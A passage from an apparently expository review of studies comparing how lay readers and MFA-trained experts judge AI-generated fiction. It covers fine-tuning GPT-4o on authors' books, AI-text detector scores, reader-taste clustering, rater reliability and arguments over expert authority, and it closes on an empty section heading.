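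Five lay votes per pair were also too few to judge individual passages reliably, because lay readers agreed so little about the quality of the imitations (a kappa of 0.08). If we take kappa as a rough measure of one reader's reliability, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of about 0.30 for five readers and 0.62 for nineteen. *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models* also collected five lay ratings per story, citing research that treats five as the minimum for reliable judgements of creativity.

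### Training GPT-4o on one author's books

The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on the works of 30 living authors from their list. They chose GPT-4o because it was the only one of the three models that its maker allowed customers to fine-tune in this way. For each author, they followed these steps:

1. They bought the author's books in electronic form and cut them into excerpts of 250 to 650 words.
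2. They had GPT-4o summarise what happens in each excerpt.
3. They trained a copy of GPT-4o to turn each summary back into the author's actual words.
4. They gave the trained copy the summary of the test passage, which they had left out of the training data, and had it write a new version.

They regenerated any passage that copied phrases from the original or left out some of the required content. They then had GPT-4o correct the grammar, spelling, awkward phrasing and logical inconsistencies. They paired each of the 30 finished passages with all three human imitations of the same author, which made 90 pairs. Three experts and 21 lay readers judged each pair.

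After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the machine's passages on both questions. The change was far larger among experts. On quality, they chose GPT-4o's passage 19% of the time when it was prompted and 58% of the time after it was fine-tuned. For lay readers, the figure rose from 62% to 70%. These comparisons are approximate because the prompted passages covered all 50 authors and the fine-tuned ones only 30.

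The earlier paper found no significant difference between the groups after fine-tuning. On quality, a majority of experts preferred the machine's passage in 62.2% of the 90 pairs, and a majority of lay judges did in 68.9%. With so few pairs, that gap could easily arise by chance. In the larger sample, the difference was significant (p = 0.00006), so after fine-tuning both groups preferred the same kind of passage, but at different rates.

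Readers' judgments of style and quality sometimes differed. With both groups combined, readers chose the machine's imitation of Kazuo Ishiguro over a human writer's as closer in style 94% of the time, but as better written only 49% of the time. For Tony Tulathimutte, they chose the machine's imitation 18% of the time for style and 56% of the time for quality.

The amount of an author's text used for training had no detectable relationship with how often readers preferred the machine's writing, although it ranged from 0.89 million tokens (words or parts of words) for Tulathimutte to 10.9 million for Orhan Pamuk. The median cost of training a model and generating 100,000 words was $81, compared with the $25,000 that the writers would have earned for the same length at the experiment's rates. The $81 covers only raw text, which someone would still have to turn into a coherent book.

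### Why the experts' verdict changed

Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to the removal of clichés, ornate prose, needless explanation and other habits that experts dislike and that mark a text as machine-written. In one of the test passages, by Junot Díaz, a man's fiancée discovers that he has cheated on her with fifty women. Gemini's prompted version includes "a suffocating blanket of remorse" and describes the beach as stretching out "like a metaphor for the distance between you". The fine-tuned GPT-4o instead uses jokes, slang and Spanish, as Díaz does. All three experts found the human imitation closer to Díaz than Gemini's version, and the fine-tuned version closer than the human imitation.

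To test this explanation, the researchers used Pangram, a program that estimates how likely it is that an AI wrote a text. It flagged 97% of the prompted passages, 3% of the fine-tuned ones (one of 30) and none of the human ones. A second detector, GPTZero, flagged 91% of the prompted passages and none of the fine-tuned ones.

When experts judged the quality of prompted and human passages, their predicted chance of choosing a passage fell from 69% when the detector's score was 0.1 to 31% when it was 0.9. For lay readers, the chance rose from 44% to 56%.

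This relationship is less informative than it looks because Pangram's score mostly indicates whether a person or a model wrote the passage. Most human passages scored near 0 and most prompted ones near 1, so the falling curve for experts largely reflects their preference for the human writing. After fine-tuning, nearly all the passages had low scores, which left little variation to study. The prediction for experts at a score of 0.9 was then 68%, with a wide confidence interval of 37% to 89%.

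A mediation analysis looked more closely at clichés. This kind of analysis estimates how much of the relationship between two things is accounted for by a third, in this case how much of the link between the detector's score and the experts' choices was due to clichés. The researchers measured clichés as:

cliché density = words in clichés / total words × 100

A 400-word passage with 20 words in clichés would have a density of 5. Claude Opus 4.1 listed possible clichés in every passage, and two of the researchers reviewed the lists separately. They counted only the phrases that both considered clichés.

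Cliché density accounted for 16.4% of the link between detector scores and experts' preferences in the prompted condition. After fine-tuning, it accounted for 1.3%, which was not statistically significant. These results fit the researchers' explanation, but most of the link in the prompted condition remains unexplained. Cliché density and two other features of the text together accounted for only 25.4% of it.

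Judging by this analysis, clichés were therefore at most a small part of what experts disliked. The rest could include faults that are harder to count, such as explaining a character's feelings too fully or using the same polite voice for every narrator. The analysis is also correlational, because the researchers didn't vary the number of clichés while keeping the rest of each passage the same. A more direct test would be to have an editor remove the clichés from the prompted passages, then ask experts to judge the passages again.

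Clichés and similar habits may lower the experts' opinion of a passage because they are bad writing, or because they reveal that a machine wrote it. Experts who recognised ChatGPT's style could have voted against it on principle, and fine-tuning would then have worked partly by hiding that a machine wrote the passage. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, because readers didn't guess who had written each passage.

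Prejudice probably doesn't explain the whole reversal, though. In the research on labels described earlier, disclosing an AI author lowered ratings by about 6%. Under the assumptions used there to interpret Sears and Weisberg's results, a penalty that size would turn an even choice between two passages into a 57–43 split, whereas GPT-4o's share among experts rose by 39 percentage points. Writers may well dislike AI more than the general public does, but their aversion would have to be several times as strong to produce that change on its own.

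Extra books brought no benefit, which gives some support to the idea that fine-tuning mostly removes bad habits. A model might need only a few hundred excerpts to stop writing like a chatbot, whereas learning the finer points of an author's voice should take more. However, even the smallest collection of training text may have been large enough for both. Researchers could test this by training a model on one author and having it imitate another. If its prose improved as much as it did after training on the imitated author, the model would not have needed that author's books.

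### Limits of the reversal

The human passages in this experiment were imitations of famous authors. The writers, who were paid $75, were mostly MFA students or recent graduates aged 25 to 35, and several had won fellowships or signed publishing contracts. The researchers didn't use the famous authors' own passages because readers might have recognised them or found them online. The results therefore don't show that readers prefer a machine's imitation of an author such as Han Kang to the author's own writing.

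Writers may also do worse when imitating an author than when writing in their own voice. One said in a later interview that "there are constraints on my time", although the task had no deadline, and described the task partly as paid labour. But the writers also had some advantages, since they could choose an author they knew well and take as long as they liked.

The fine-tuned model was trained to turn hundreds or thousands of summaries into an author's prose, while the writers had only 20 samples. Its training data contained on average 583 times as many tokens as the prompts. It also included the rest of the book the test passage came from, so the model could learn the characters' history and manner of speaking. Some writers had probably read those books too, but not to prepare for this exercise.

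The prompt supplied the events, so nobody had to invent a plot. The instructions for judging quality covered coherence, fluency and effectiveness but not originality, which may also have helped the machines. An odd but memorable passage could easily lose to a smooth one on those criteria.

The expert judges were also competing writers, which could bias the results in either direction. They had a professional interest in seeing people win, which might have increased their preference for human writing if they recognised the prompted passages. The same interest makes their preference for the fine-tuned passages more striking. But they had also done the same exercise, so they might have been unusually critical of another writer's attempt. A panel of editors who had not taken part would avoid both problems.

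The evidence that experts preferred the fine-tuned model on quality is also weaker than the number of judgements suggests. The study's standard errors account for each reader judging several pairs, but not for each machine passage appearing in three of them. If all 90 pairs were independent and experts had no real preference, the majority would choose the machine passage in 40% to 60% of pairs in 95 out of 100 such experiments, so the observed 62.2% would be just outside the range expected by chance. If the three pairs that shared a machine passage always had the same result, there would in effect be only 30 pairs, and the range would be about 32% to 68%. The true range is probably somewhere between these two. The experts' 81.1% on style is well outside both.

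Readers preferred the machine's writing on quality for 28 of the 30 authors, but lay readers made seven-eighths of those judgements. The result is strong evidence that the lay preference extends across many authors, but it provides little evidence about the experts' preferences.

All the models date from 2024, and only GPT-4o was fine-tuned. Experts had found Claude's prompted passages much better than GPT-4o's, so fine-tuning Claude might have produced a smaller improvement or a better final result. Chakrabarty and colleagues also cite a blind quiz that *The New York Times* published in March 2026, in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI-generated text. That is close to the 57% for lay readers and prompted models in the experiment, but it combines all participants, so we can't tell from it whether trained writers still disagree with other readers.

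### Original stories and Spanish microfiction

Imitating a summarised passage leaves out much of what makes fiction creative, so it would be useful to have both groups judge original stories as well. *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models* had both groups rate original five-sentence stories for creativity, originality, surprise and effectiveness. The trained judges also guessed whether a person or an AI had written each story. The explicit originality rating addresses a gap in the instructions for the imitation experiment, but five sentences leave even less room than 450 words to develop a character or a plot.

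A study of Spanish microfiction also used two groups of readers, but their ratings can't be compared directly. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Write Like Borges?*, Aleman Manzanarez, de la Cruz Arana and colleagues (2025) developed a fifteen-item questionnaire based on how publishers assess manuscripts. The questions cover, for instance, whether a story has more than a literal meaning, whether it uses language in an original way, and whether the reader would give it as a present. According to the methods section, five literary scholars used it to rate six stories by human authors, and sixteen members of a reading club rated six stories by machines. Higher marks from the scholars could therefore reflect either more generous rating or better stories.

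The scholars gave their highest average marks, 3.0 and 3.1 out of 5, to the two stories by a well-known author. Aleman Manzanarez and colleagues take this as a sign that the questionnaire can detect expertise. However, the two stories by a beginner scored at least as well on average as the two by a writer with some magazine publications, so the marks didn't rise steadily with experience. With only two stories per author, an author's ability is also hard to separate from the appeal of a particular story.

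The club members slightly preferred three stories by ChatGPT-3.5 to three by Monterroso, a version of GPT-2 that the researchers had fine-tuned on about 1,200 Spanish microfictions. Fine-tuning on human fiction therefore doesn't guarantee that readers will prefer the result, at least when the original model is much weaker than its competitor. Monterroso was also trained on a whole genre, so it had no single author's voice to imitate.

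## What lay and expert readers notice

Lay readers and experts may disagree about a passage because they notice different things in it, or because they notice the same things but value them differently. Researchers have investigated this by measuring which properties of a text predict a reader's ratings and by asking readers for their reasons.

In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco and colleagues combined five existing datasets with a total of 1,471 stories and 101 annotators: 68 management students, ten Mechanical Turk workers, ten writing students and, by the paper's count, 13 literary experts. They hypothesized that studies of machine fiction conflict largely because readers value different things.

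### Turning ratings into a model of taste

The researchers first had software measure 17 features of every text.

| Group | Features |
|---|---|
| Reading difficulty | SMOG index, which estimates the years of schooling a reader needs from the number of long words |
| Sentences and words | Sentence length; variation in sentence length ("rhythm"); grammatical depth; deepest nesting of clauses; variety of vocabulary; number of kinds of rhetorical device |
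| Coherence | Whether the same people and things recur in neighbouring sentences; similarity of neighbouring sentences; similarity of topics across the whole text |
| Themes | Number of topics; how evenly the text covers its themes; how closely the themes are linked |
| Emotion | Average mood; variation in mood; how often the main emotion changes |
| Predictability | How probable a language model finds the text |

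They then pictured a reader's overall liking for a text, or utility, as a weighted sum of these features:

U = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₇x₁₇

Each x is the text's value for one feature, and each w is how much that reader cares about that feature. Suppose there are only two features, ease of reading and variety of rhetorical devices, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Story A scores 0.9 for ease and 0.3 for variety, and story B scores 0.4 for ease and 0.8 for variety.

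| Reader | Weight on ease | Weight on variety | Utility of A | Utility of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.63 + 0.09 = 0.72 | 0.28 + 0.24 = 0.52 |
| Ben | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.27 + 0.21 = 0.48 | 0.12 + 0.56 = 0.68 |

Ana and Ben agree completely about what each story is like, but Ana prefers A and Ben prefers B. Their average utility is 0.60 for both stories, even though neither reader values the two equally.

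Real readers don't report their weights, so the researchers inferred what mattered from the ratings. They put each reader's total marks on a scale from 0 to 1, as described earlier, and paired texts with different scores. For each pair, they subtracted one text's features from the other's. In the example, A minus B is 0.5 for ease and −0.5 for variety. The model receives this difference and the reader's choice, which is A for Ana and B for Ben. It also receives the same pair in reverse, so that the order of the texts carries no information.

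The researchers trained a separate random forest on each reader's pairs. A random forest combines many decision trees, each of which applies a series of tests, such as whether the first story's sentences are at least four words longer on average. The forest's prediction is the story that most of the trees select. Random forests predicted unseen choices better than logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of features. This suggests that a weighted sum is too simple to describe readers' taste. A reader might like longer sentences only up to a point, for example, or only when the words are easy.

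To find out which features mattered to a reader, the researchers calculated how well questions about each feature separated the pairs by outcome. They used a measure of how mixed a group of pairs is:

impurity = 2p(1 − p)

Here p is the share of pairs in which the reader preferred the first story. If the reader preferred the first story in 50 of 100 pairs, the impurity is 0.5. Suppose a question about ease splits the pairs into two groups of 50, and the first story wins 40 times in one group and 10 times in the other. Each group then has an impurity of 0.32, and the reduction of 0.18 counts towards the importance of ease. If a question about rhetorical devices instead splits them so that the first story wins 26 times in one group and 24 in the other, the reduction is less than 0.001.

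Each reader had 17 importance scores. A clustering algorithm then divided the readers into two groups based on how similar their scores were, without any information about who was an expert.

### The two clusters

Most of the management students and Mechanical Turk workers fell into one cluster, and most of the experts into the other. The writing students were more evenly divided. Important features for the mainly lay cluster included sentence length, grammatical depth, nested clauses, vocabulary and reading difficulty. The spread of themes, sentence rhythm, rhetorical variety and mood were among the important features for the mainly expert cluster. Predictability mattered about equally to both.

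Marco and colleagues conclude that lay readers like elaborate sentences and a rich vocabulary as long as the text remains easy to read. The film synopses by BART-large, which the management students tended to prefer, had longer and grammatically deeper sentences than the human ones. The researchers infer that experts like a more neutral average mood, more variation in mood and less predictable steps from one sentence to the next. GPT-4's synopses had an average mood of 0.78, where 0 is neutral, compared with 0.05 for Patricio Pron's.

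These conclusions about what readers like are less secure than the importance scores, which don't show whether a reader likes or dislikes a feature. A reader who loves long sentences could have the same scores as one who hates them. To tell likes from dislikes, the researchers compared the average features of the texts each group tended to prefer with those of the other texts. But a group can prefer texts despite some of their features. For example, BART-large's synopses, which the students tended to prefer, also used fewer kinds of rhetorical device than the human ones (an average of 0.7, compared with 1.7), but this doesn't show that the students disliked metaphors.

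Some of the measurements also look wrong. The vocabulary score divides one count by another, so it can't be negative, yet the published averages are −646 for the human synopses and −239 for BART-large's. The paper treats the less negative number as a sign of richer vocabulary. BART-large's average on the SMOG index is 3.8, which is hard to believe for film synopses with 28-word sentences, since a text with no words of three or more syllables scores 3.1. The formula also calls for a sample of 30 sentences, and an 80-word synopsis has about three.

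The finding about long sentences doesn't depend on these numbers. The claim about easy reading has some separate support, because the students rated BART-large's synopses higher for grammar and understandability. The synopses provide little support for the claim about rich vocabulary.

### How the clusters relate to preferences for machine text

The preference rate for machine text was 57.59% in the synopsis data, 22.95% for the writing students, 13.12% for the experts who read Pron and GPT-4, and 2.16% for those who read the *New Yorker* set. The paper's discussion of these rates leaves out HANNA, the fifth dataset, in which Mechanical Turk workers rated human stories higher on every criterion. Readers in the lay cluster therefore don't always prefer machine text. A lay reader who likes clear, elaborate sentences will choose the human story if an old model's story is incoherent.

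Marco and colleagues explain the rates by how closely machine texts resembled the texts that readers liked. They plotted every text by its features on a two-dimensional map and marked the average position of each reader's favourites. In the synopsis data, these averages fell in a central area that contained about 50 of BART-large's 61 synopses and about 39 of the 61 human ones. In the *New Yorker* data, the averages fell almost entirely among the human stories.

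This is weaker evidence than it seems. Even 15 synopses picked at random will usually have an average position near the middle of the map. The experts' favourites in the *New Yorker* data were nearly all human stories, so their average position had to be among the human stories, whatever the experts' reasons for preferring them. The synopsis map also captures only about 35% of the variation in the features, so texts that look close together on it may differ considerably in other ways.

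### Differences between readers or between datasets

The main weakness of the study is that the lay readers and the experts rated different texts. A feature can only be important in a model if it varies between texts. A three-sentence synopsis has little room to change mood or develop themes, so the management students had little chance to show that they cared about these things. A 1,400-word story gives an expert many more chances to do so.

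The questionnaires may also have affected the clusters. The management students' total marks included readability and understandability, while the totals of the experts who rated the *New Yorker* set included clichés, structure and subtext. If the two groups had swapped questionnaires, the students' totals might have depended more on theme and the experts' more on clarity, even if nobody's taste had changed.

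Some of the expert models were also based on few stories. An expert who judged three sets of four stories and gave each story a different total would produce 66 pairs from only 12 stories, three of them human. Almost any feature that distinguished *The New Yorker* from the language models could then seem important to that expert. In the synopsis data, 20 of the 68 students knew who or what had written each text, but the paper describes all the ratings as blind, and its 17 features don't include the authorship label.

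HANNA's raters tended to join the management students' cluster, even though its texts are mostly longer than the synopses and come from different models. This suggests that the clusters also reflect the readers, but the evidence is modest because there were only ten workers, and three of them supplied most of the ratings.

Giving both groups the same stories is a better check. In *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, the two trained judges rated people's five-sentence stories 1.25 points higher for creativity than the models' on a five-point scale, while lay readers rated the models' stories 1.19 points higher. The researchers then estimated how the ratings changed with each of several features when the others stayed the same. A positive estimate means that a higher value of that feature went with a higher creativity rating.

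| Feature | Trained judges | Lay readers |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in content from other stories on the same prompt | 0.56 | −0.32 |
| Number of different words | 0.03 (not significant) | 0.37 |
| Novelty, based on how unrelated the story's main words are | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.20 |
| Surprise, based on changes between sentences | 0.09 | −0.08 (not significant) |

These results broadly resemble the two clusters, in that lay readers rewarded a large vocabulary and trained judges rewarded unusual content. But the models' stories used more words and were more alike in content than the human ones, and the analysis didn't control for whether a person or a model wrote each story. If lay readers had preferred the models' stories for another reason, such as tone, the results could have been much the same.

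Each trained judge read all 431 stories, while the lay readers rated about 14 each on average. The phrase "in the heart of the" appeared 33 times in the models' stories, whereas no five-word phrase appeared more than twice in the human ones. A reader may find one magical library in the heart of an ancient city charming, but a judge who has read dozens of similar openings is likely to be tired of them. Part of the difference in taste may therefore have developed during the experiment.

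### Reasons for choosing a passage

Readers' explanations can reveal things that none of the 17 features measure. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, where lay and expert judges read the same passages, lay judges often praised a passage for flowing well or being organised or easy to follow. They also mentioned its emotional effect, usually in general terms such as "moving" or "powerful". Experts wrote more about the narrator's voice, the characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax, and more often quoted a line to show how it produced its effect.

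In one pair of passages, a man named Kant comes out in an email to his family, friends and colleagues. An expert chose the second passage for its "much more idiosyncratic narrative voice", which brought Kant to life by conveying his humour and the time he spends online. A lay judge preferred the first, writing, "I found the second excerpt hard to grasp at first, had to reread." Both judges noticed the second passage's conversational manner, but the lay judge found that it got in the way of the story.

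Lay judges sometimes chose the more ornate passage. In a pair imitating Marilynne Robinson, a lay judge and an expert both preferred the fine-tuned model's version, an elaborate meditation on longing. The lay judge called it poetic and picked out a sentence about a wild berry as a beautiful image. The expert gave a more technical explanation, admiring the rhythm of a series of short parallel clauses about the wind, the sun and the evening moths.

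Experts wrote longer explanations than lay readers, averaging 126 words to their 79, but this doesn't show that experts noticed more. All the experts had taught undergraduate writing classes, so they were used to explaining why a sentence succeeds or fails, and they earned $75 for ten comparisons of quality. A lay reader may respond strongly to a narrator's voice but write only that the passage was "powerful", because she has never had to explain such a response.

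The instructions mentioned fluency, which could also have influenced what people wrote. A lay judge who praised a passage for its flow may have been answering the question as asked. The paper gives examples of each kind of reason but doesn't count how often each group used it, so it illustrates the contrast but gives little sense of its size.

Experts often objected to writing that explained its meaning too directly. In a pair of passages imitating Annie Ernaux, a girl from a working-class family eats in an expensive restaurant. Two experts criticised the version that explained her discomfort and the class difference, and preferred the one in which she watches another girl eat yogurt and admits that she didn't know what yogurt was. A reader who values clarity could reasonably find the explanation helpful because it leaves no doubt about what the scene means.

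One lay judge complained that the sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace were unbearably long. Wallace was known for very long sentences, so their length would be a poor reason to reject the passage as an imitation, but a better reason to rate its quality lower. The complaint is also compatible with the lay cluster's apparent liking for longer sentences. BART-large's sentences averaged 28 words and the human writers' averaged 25, and a reader can like slightly longer sentences but still dislike one that fills half a page.

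### Surface fluency as a fault or a preference

Marco and colleagues call the lay cluster "surface-focused". Prose has surface fluency when correct grammar, clear sentences and obvious connections between them make it easy to read. A passage can have this fluency without saying anything new or having much depth. Whether the lay readers are making a mistake depends on what they are trying to judge, although "surface-focused" can sound like a criticism of them.

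Ease of reading is a good reason to prefer one passage over another, but smooth prose can mislead readers who are judging whether a text makes sense. In BART-large's synopsis, a father marries after his death, and missing that contradiction is an error rather than a matter of taste.

*Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models* suggests that complex language may create an illusion of creativity for untrained readers. The lay readers rated the models' stories as more original even though they had received definitions of creativity, novelty and surprise. But what seems original depends partly on what someone has read, so an idea may be new to a reader who has read only a few stories and stale to a judge who has read hundreds. The lay readers correctly identified whether a person or an AI had written a story 81% of the time, so many of them must have given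 high marks to stories they believed an AI had written.

Expert standards also come from a particular tradition. *What is Good?* (2026) distinguishes three: rhetoric values clarity, appropriateness and persuasion; literary criticism values originality, complexity and unity; and creative writing courses emphasise voice, concrete detail and showing rather than telling. It notes that these standards can conflict, as clarity and complexity often do. The reasons judges gave in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* closely follow this division. Lay judges praised clear, orderly prose, which fits the standards of rhetoric, while the experts, nearly all of whom had studied or were studying for an MFA, applied those of creative writing courses.

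Literary theory also gives readers some authority. *Calibrated Surprise* (2026) cites the critics Hans Robert Jauss and Wolfgang Iser, for whom a work's meaning depends partly on the expectations readers bring to it. The paper argues that an audience's reasonable expectations are legitimate regardless of what the author intended. A reader can reasonably expect to be able to follow a story, but expecting every narrator to speak plainly would rule out a good deal of fiction.

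Experts respond to fluency too. In a later interview, one expert judge said she had been "looking primarily for just readability" and worried that she had chosen easier passages over more unusual ones. She said this after learning that she had preferred some passages written by AI, which may have made her more critical of her own reasons. Still, her account suggests that trained readers can favor passages that are easy to read when they compare short passages without context.

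Researchers could distinguish a mistake from a preference by showing readers what they had missed and asking them to choose again. They could point out a contradiction in the plot, explain why a narrator is being evasive, or show ten other stories with the same opening. If a reader then changed her mind, her first choice probably depended on something she had overlooked. A reader who still preferred the clearer story would be hard to accuse of inattention. None of these studies asked readers to choose again in this way.

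## How far raters agree, and who counts as an expert

If lay readers and experts still disagree after reading the same story carefully, researchers have to decide whose judgement to use. Creativity researchers have usually chosen experts, following a method that the psychologist Teresa Amabile introduced in 1982.

### The Consensual Assessment Technique

In Amabile's Consensual Assessment Technique, researchers ask people to make something, such as a collage or a short poem, and recruit several experts in that field to rate the results for creativity. The experts work separately and compare the pieces with one another, not with an outside standard. Researchers then check how far the ratings agree and average them.

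Experts using the technique receive no definition of creativity, no rubric and no training. Kaufman and Baer (2012), in *Beyond New and Appropriate*, explain that if psychologists told experts how to judge, they would in effect remove the expertise they had recruited them for. The experts who rated stories with the TTCW, by contrast, had to answer its fourteen questions whether or not they thought those were the right questions. The judges in the paired-passage experiment had more freedom, but their instructions still listed qualities to consider.

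Kaufman and Baer argue that only later experts can reverse a field's verdict on a work. In their view, agreement alone doesn't make ratings valid. If nonexperts all named *Twilight* the best film of the millennium, their ratings would be reliable but not a valid measure of quality. Kaufman and Baer also acknowledge a paradox, since the most original work may change the rules that gave the experts their standing.

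### Students and writers rate the same work

Experts are expensive and hard to find, so psychologists have tested whether untrained judges could replace them. In *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique*, Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2008) used haiku on a science-fiction theme that 205 college students had each written in about ten minutes. In *Expertise, Domains, and the Consensual Assessment Technique*, Kaufman, Baer and Cole (2009) used short stories the same students had written in ten minutes, titled "2305" or "Execution".

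Ten published poets rated the poems, and ten published writers rated the stories. For each set, 106 students who had written none of the work also gave ratings. The two papers give identical ages and sex ratios for these student raters, so the same students probably rated both sets.

| | Poems | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between experts' and students' average marks | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| Reliability of the average from 10 experts | 0.83 | 0.92 |
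| Reliability of the average from 106 students | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Reliability of the average from 10 students | 0.58 | 0.53 |

The students' marks accounted for about half of the variation in the experts' marks for stories, but only about 5% for poems. Kaufman and colleagues suggest that this is because more people read fiction than poetry. The stories may also have differed from one another in more obvious ways than the poems did. Anyone can see that a writer ran out of time before reaching an ending, whereas a three-line poem has few such faults. If so, lay readers and experts might agree less about polished fiction than about these stories.

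The poets rated the poems 3.09 on average and the students rated them 4.47, which Kaufman and colleagues attribute to the poets' higher standards. However, one poem in the published results has a student average of 6.88, which is impossible on the six-point scale in the instructions. The students may have used a longer scale, in which case the poets' and students' averages aren't comparable, though this wouldn't affect the correlation.

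In *Furious Activity vs. Understanding*, Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2013) had 41 "quasi-experts", people who fall between experts and novices, rate the same stories. The table shows how closely each group's average ratings followed those of the ten professional writers.

| Raters | Number | Correlation with the professional writers |
|---|---|---|
| Students active in creativity research | 12 | 0.91 |
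| English teachers | 9 | 0.86 |
| Trainee primary school teachers | 10 | 0.80 |
| Trainee English teachers | 10 | 0.77 |
| Untrained students, full group | 106 | 0.72 |
| Untrained students, random groups | 10 | 0.56 on average |

All four quasi-expert groups agreed more closely with the professional writers than a typical group of ten untrained students did. Students of creativity research were closest, and trainee primary teachers were slightly closer than trainee English teachers, so literary study doesn't explain the order. Practice in assessing other people's work may matter more than a literature degree, at least for short pieces by amateurs.

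Kaufman and colleagues give an MFA candidate as an example of a quasi-expert. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* lists 27 of its 28 experts as MFA candidates, although almost all of them had published in literary magazines. A psychologist could reasonably classify them as either experts or quasi-experts.

### How many lay readers equal three experts

For the paired passages, Chakrabarty and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. The last column below converts their figures for writing quality into the chance that two readers from the same group chose the same passage. The conversion assumes they coded each choice as "human" or "machine".

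| Passages | Readers | Kappa | Agreement between two readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted models | MFA-trained | 0.41 | 77% |
| Prompted models | Lay | 0.08 | 55% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o | MFA-trained | 0.67 | 84% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o | Lay | 0.12 | 63% |

The experts agreed more after fine-tuning, but not because they all favoured the machine. In one breakdown that fits the published figures, all three experts chose the machine's passage in 39 of the 90 pairs, all three chose the human one in 29, and they split on the other 22. If this breakdown is right, the experts mostly agreed about which machine passages succeeded and which failed.

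Averaging over more people can compensate for the lay readers' lower agreement. If we treat kappa as a rough measure of one reader's reliability, the Spearman–Brown formula gives these results for the prompted passages:

3 experts: 3 × 0.41 / (1 + 2 × 0.41) = 0.68

24 lay readers: 24 × 0.08 / (1 + 23 × 0.08) = 0.68

The average verdict of 24 lay readers is about as stable as that of three experts. After the models were fine-tuned, the experts agreed with each other much more, and it would take about 45 lay readers to match three of them.

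Using 24 lay readers may not be cheaper than using three experts. Experts earned $7.50 per quality comparison, so three cost $22.50. Lay readers earned about $15 an hour, so 24 would cost less only if each took under 3 minutes and 45 seconds. Reading two full-length passages takes almost that long, and readers also had to explain their choice.

Adding more lay readers makes their average verdict more stable, but doesn't bring it closer to the experts' verdict. Suppose that 60% of all lay readers would choose the smoother of two passages, but only 25% of experts would. The smoother passage would win a vote among 25 lay readers about 85% of the time, and a vote among 101 lay readers about 98% of the time.

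The psychology studies allow a rough estimate of how much disagreement would remain. Unreliable marks lower the correlation between two groups, and a standard formula corrects for this:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(experts' reliability × students' reliability)

If the students shared the experts' taste and differed only through individual errors, the corrected correlation would be close to 1. It is about 0.77 for the stories and 0.25 for the poems. The students had a shared standard of their own, especially for poetry, so adding more students would not have brought their ratings into line with the poets'.

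Training might bring lay raters closer to experts. Kaufman and Baer describe a 2005 study by Dollinger and Shafran, in which five nonartists looked at drawings alongside experts' marks before rating a new set. Their ratings then correlated at 0.87 and 0.90 with those of five artists. The study involved only 20 drawings, and the nonartists all had a background in psychology, so the method may not work as well for ordinary readers and short stories. Even if it did, researchers would get a cheaper copy of the experts' judgement and would no longer learn what lay readers like.

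### The case against expert authority

Experts may agree because they learned the same rules. The ten poets in the 2008 study all answered a notice on a website for alumni of a poetry workshop, and the writers in the paired-passage experiment came from a few leading US programmes. If teachers tell every student to cut explanations, their graduates will tend to mark explanations down, whether or not readers find them helpful, so high agreement can't show that the experts are right. In the 2008 study, the students' average marks for the poems were even more reliable than the poets' (0.94 compared with 0.83), but the two sets of marks had little in common. Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that experts who agree may still have inappropriate standards or a biased agenda.

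In defense of experts, people with different training often reach similar verdicts. The creativity students had not trained in a writing workshop, yet their ratings were very close to the professional writers'. In another comparison that Kaufman and Baer describe, three kinds of expert rated 27 stories. Creative writers' ratings correlated at 0.69 with schoolteachers' and 0.67 with psychologists'. Workshop habits alone can't explain that much agreement. But the teachers and psychologists agreed with each other much more closely, at 0.90, so the writers may also have had standards that the other two groups didn't share.

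The MFA is also one tradition among several, and its advice has changed. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* cites the literary critic Mark McGurl, who describes a shift from "show, don't tell" in the 1940s and 1950s to "find your voice" in the 1960s and 1970s. Another scholar, John Aldridge, accused MFA programmes of producing "clonal fabrications of writers". Some of the experiment's judges agreed. One said that "the homogenizing voice of AI is not different from the homogenizing impulse" of these programmes, and another said students arrive having all read the same books.

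Chakrabarty and colleagues defend their choice of judges by pointing to the success of MFA graduates. When *The New Yorker* named twenty important fiction writers under 40 in 2010, seventeen had the degree. They also quote a literary agent who looks favourably on applicants with an MFA because the degree shows they are serious. This is good evidence that MFA-trained readers represent American literary publishing, but much weaker evidence that they are good judges of writing in general, because a critic of that world would expect it to reward its own graduates.

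Most people who buy novels have no such training. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe college-educated readers as generally representative of the book-buying public, and Kaufman and colleagues accept that a film studio may learn more about likely ticket sales from ordinary viewers than from experts. A publisher that wants to know whether readers will enjoy a thriller has a similar reason to ask ordinary readers. Lay ratings are closer to the market than expert ratings, but they don't measure sales, because someone paid to compare two excerpts has not chosen the book, spent money on it or decided whether to read another chapter.

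Some lay readers may be experts of another kind. Kaufman and Baer note that a specialist in haiku may be a poor judge of sonnets, and that distinguished poets may be a poor choice for judging nine-year-olds' poems. By the same reasoning, someone who reads a hundred crime novels a year may know better than a literary novelist whether a twist is stale. Research on films suggests that such enthusiasts' judgments fall between those of professional critics and students. Ratings on IMDb, which attracts many amateur critics, correlated at 0.72 with professional critics' ratings and at 0.65 with students', while the critics' and students' ratings correlated with each other at only 0.43.

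Studies of machine-written fiction have mostly sorted readers by degree or profession, so a devoted crime reader without a writing qualification counts as a lay reader. Visitors to Mark Lawrence's blog come closest to a panel of genre enthusiasts, since many of them presumably read fantasy. They preferred the AI stories, but Lawrence didn't select them for their knowledge, and the stories were very short.

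These objections are strongest against the claim that experts measure quality for everyone. Experts remain the best judges of whether a story meets the standards of their own field, which is close to what Kaufman and Baer mean by creativity. But agreement among a field's members can't show whether its standards deserve respect.

### Writers who learned they had preferred machine text

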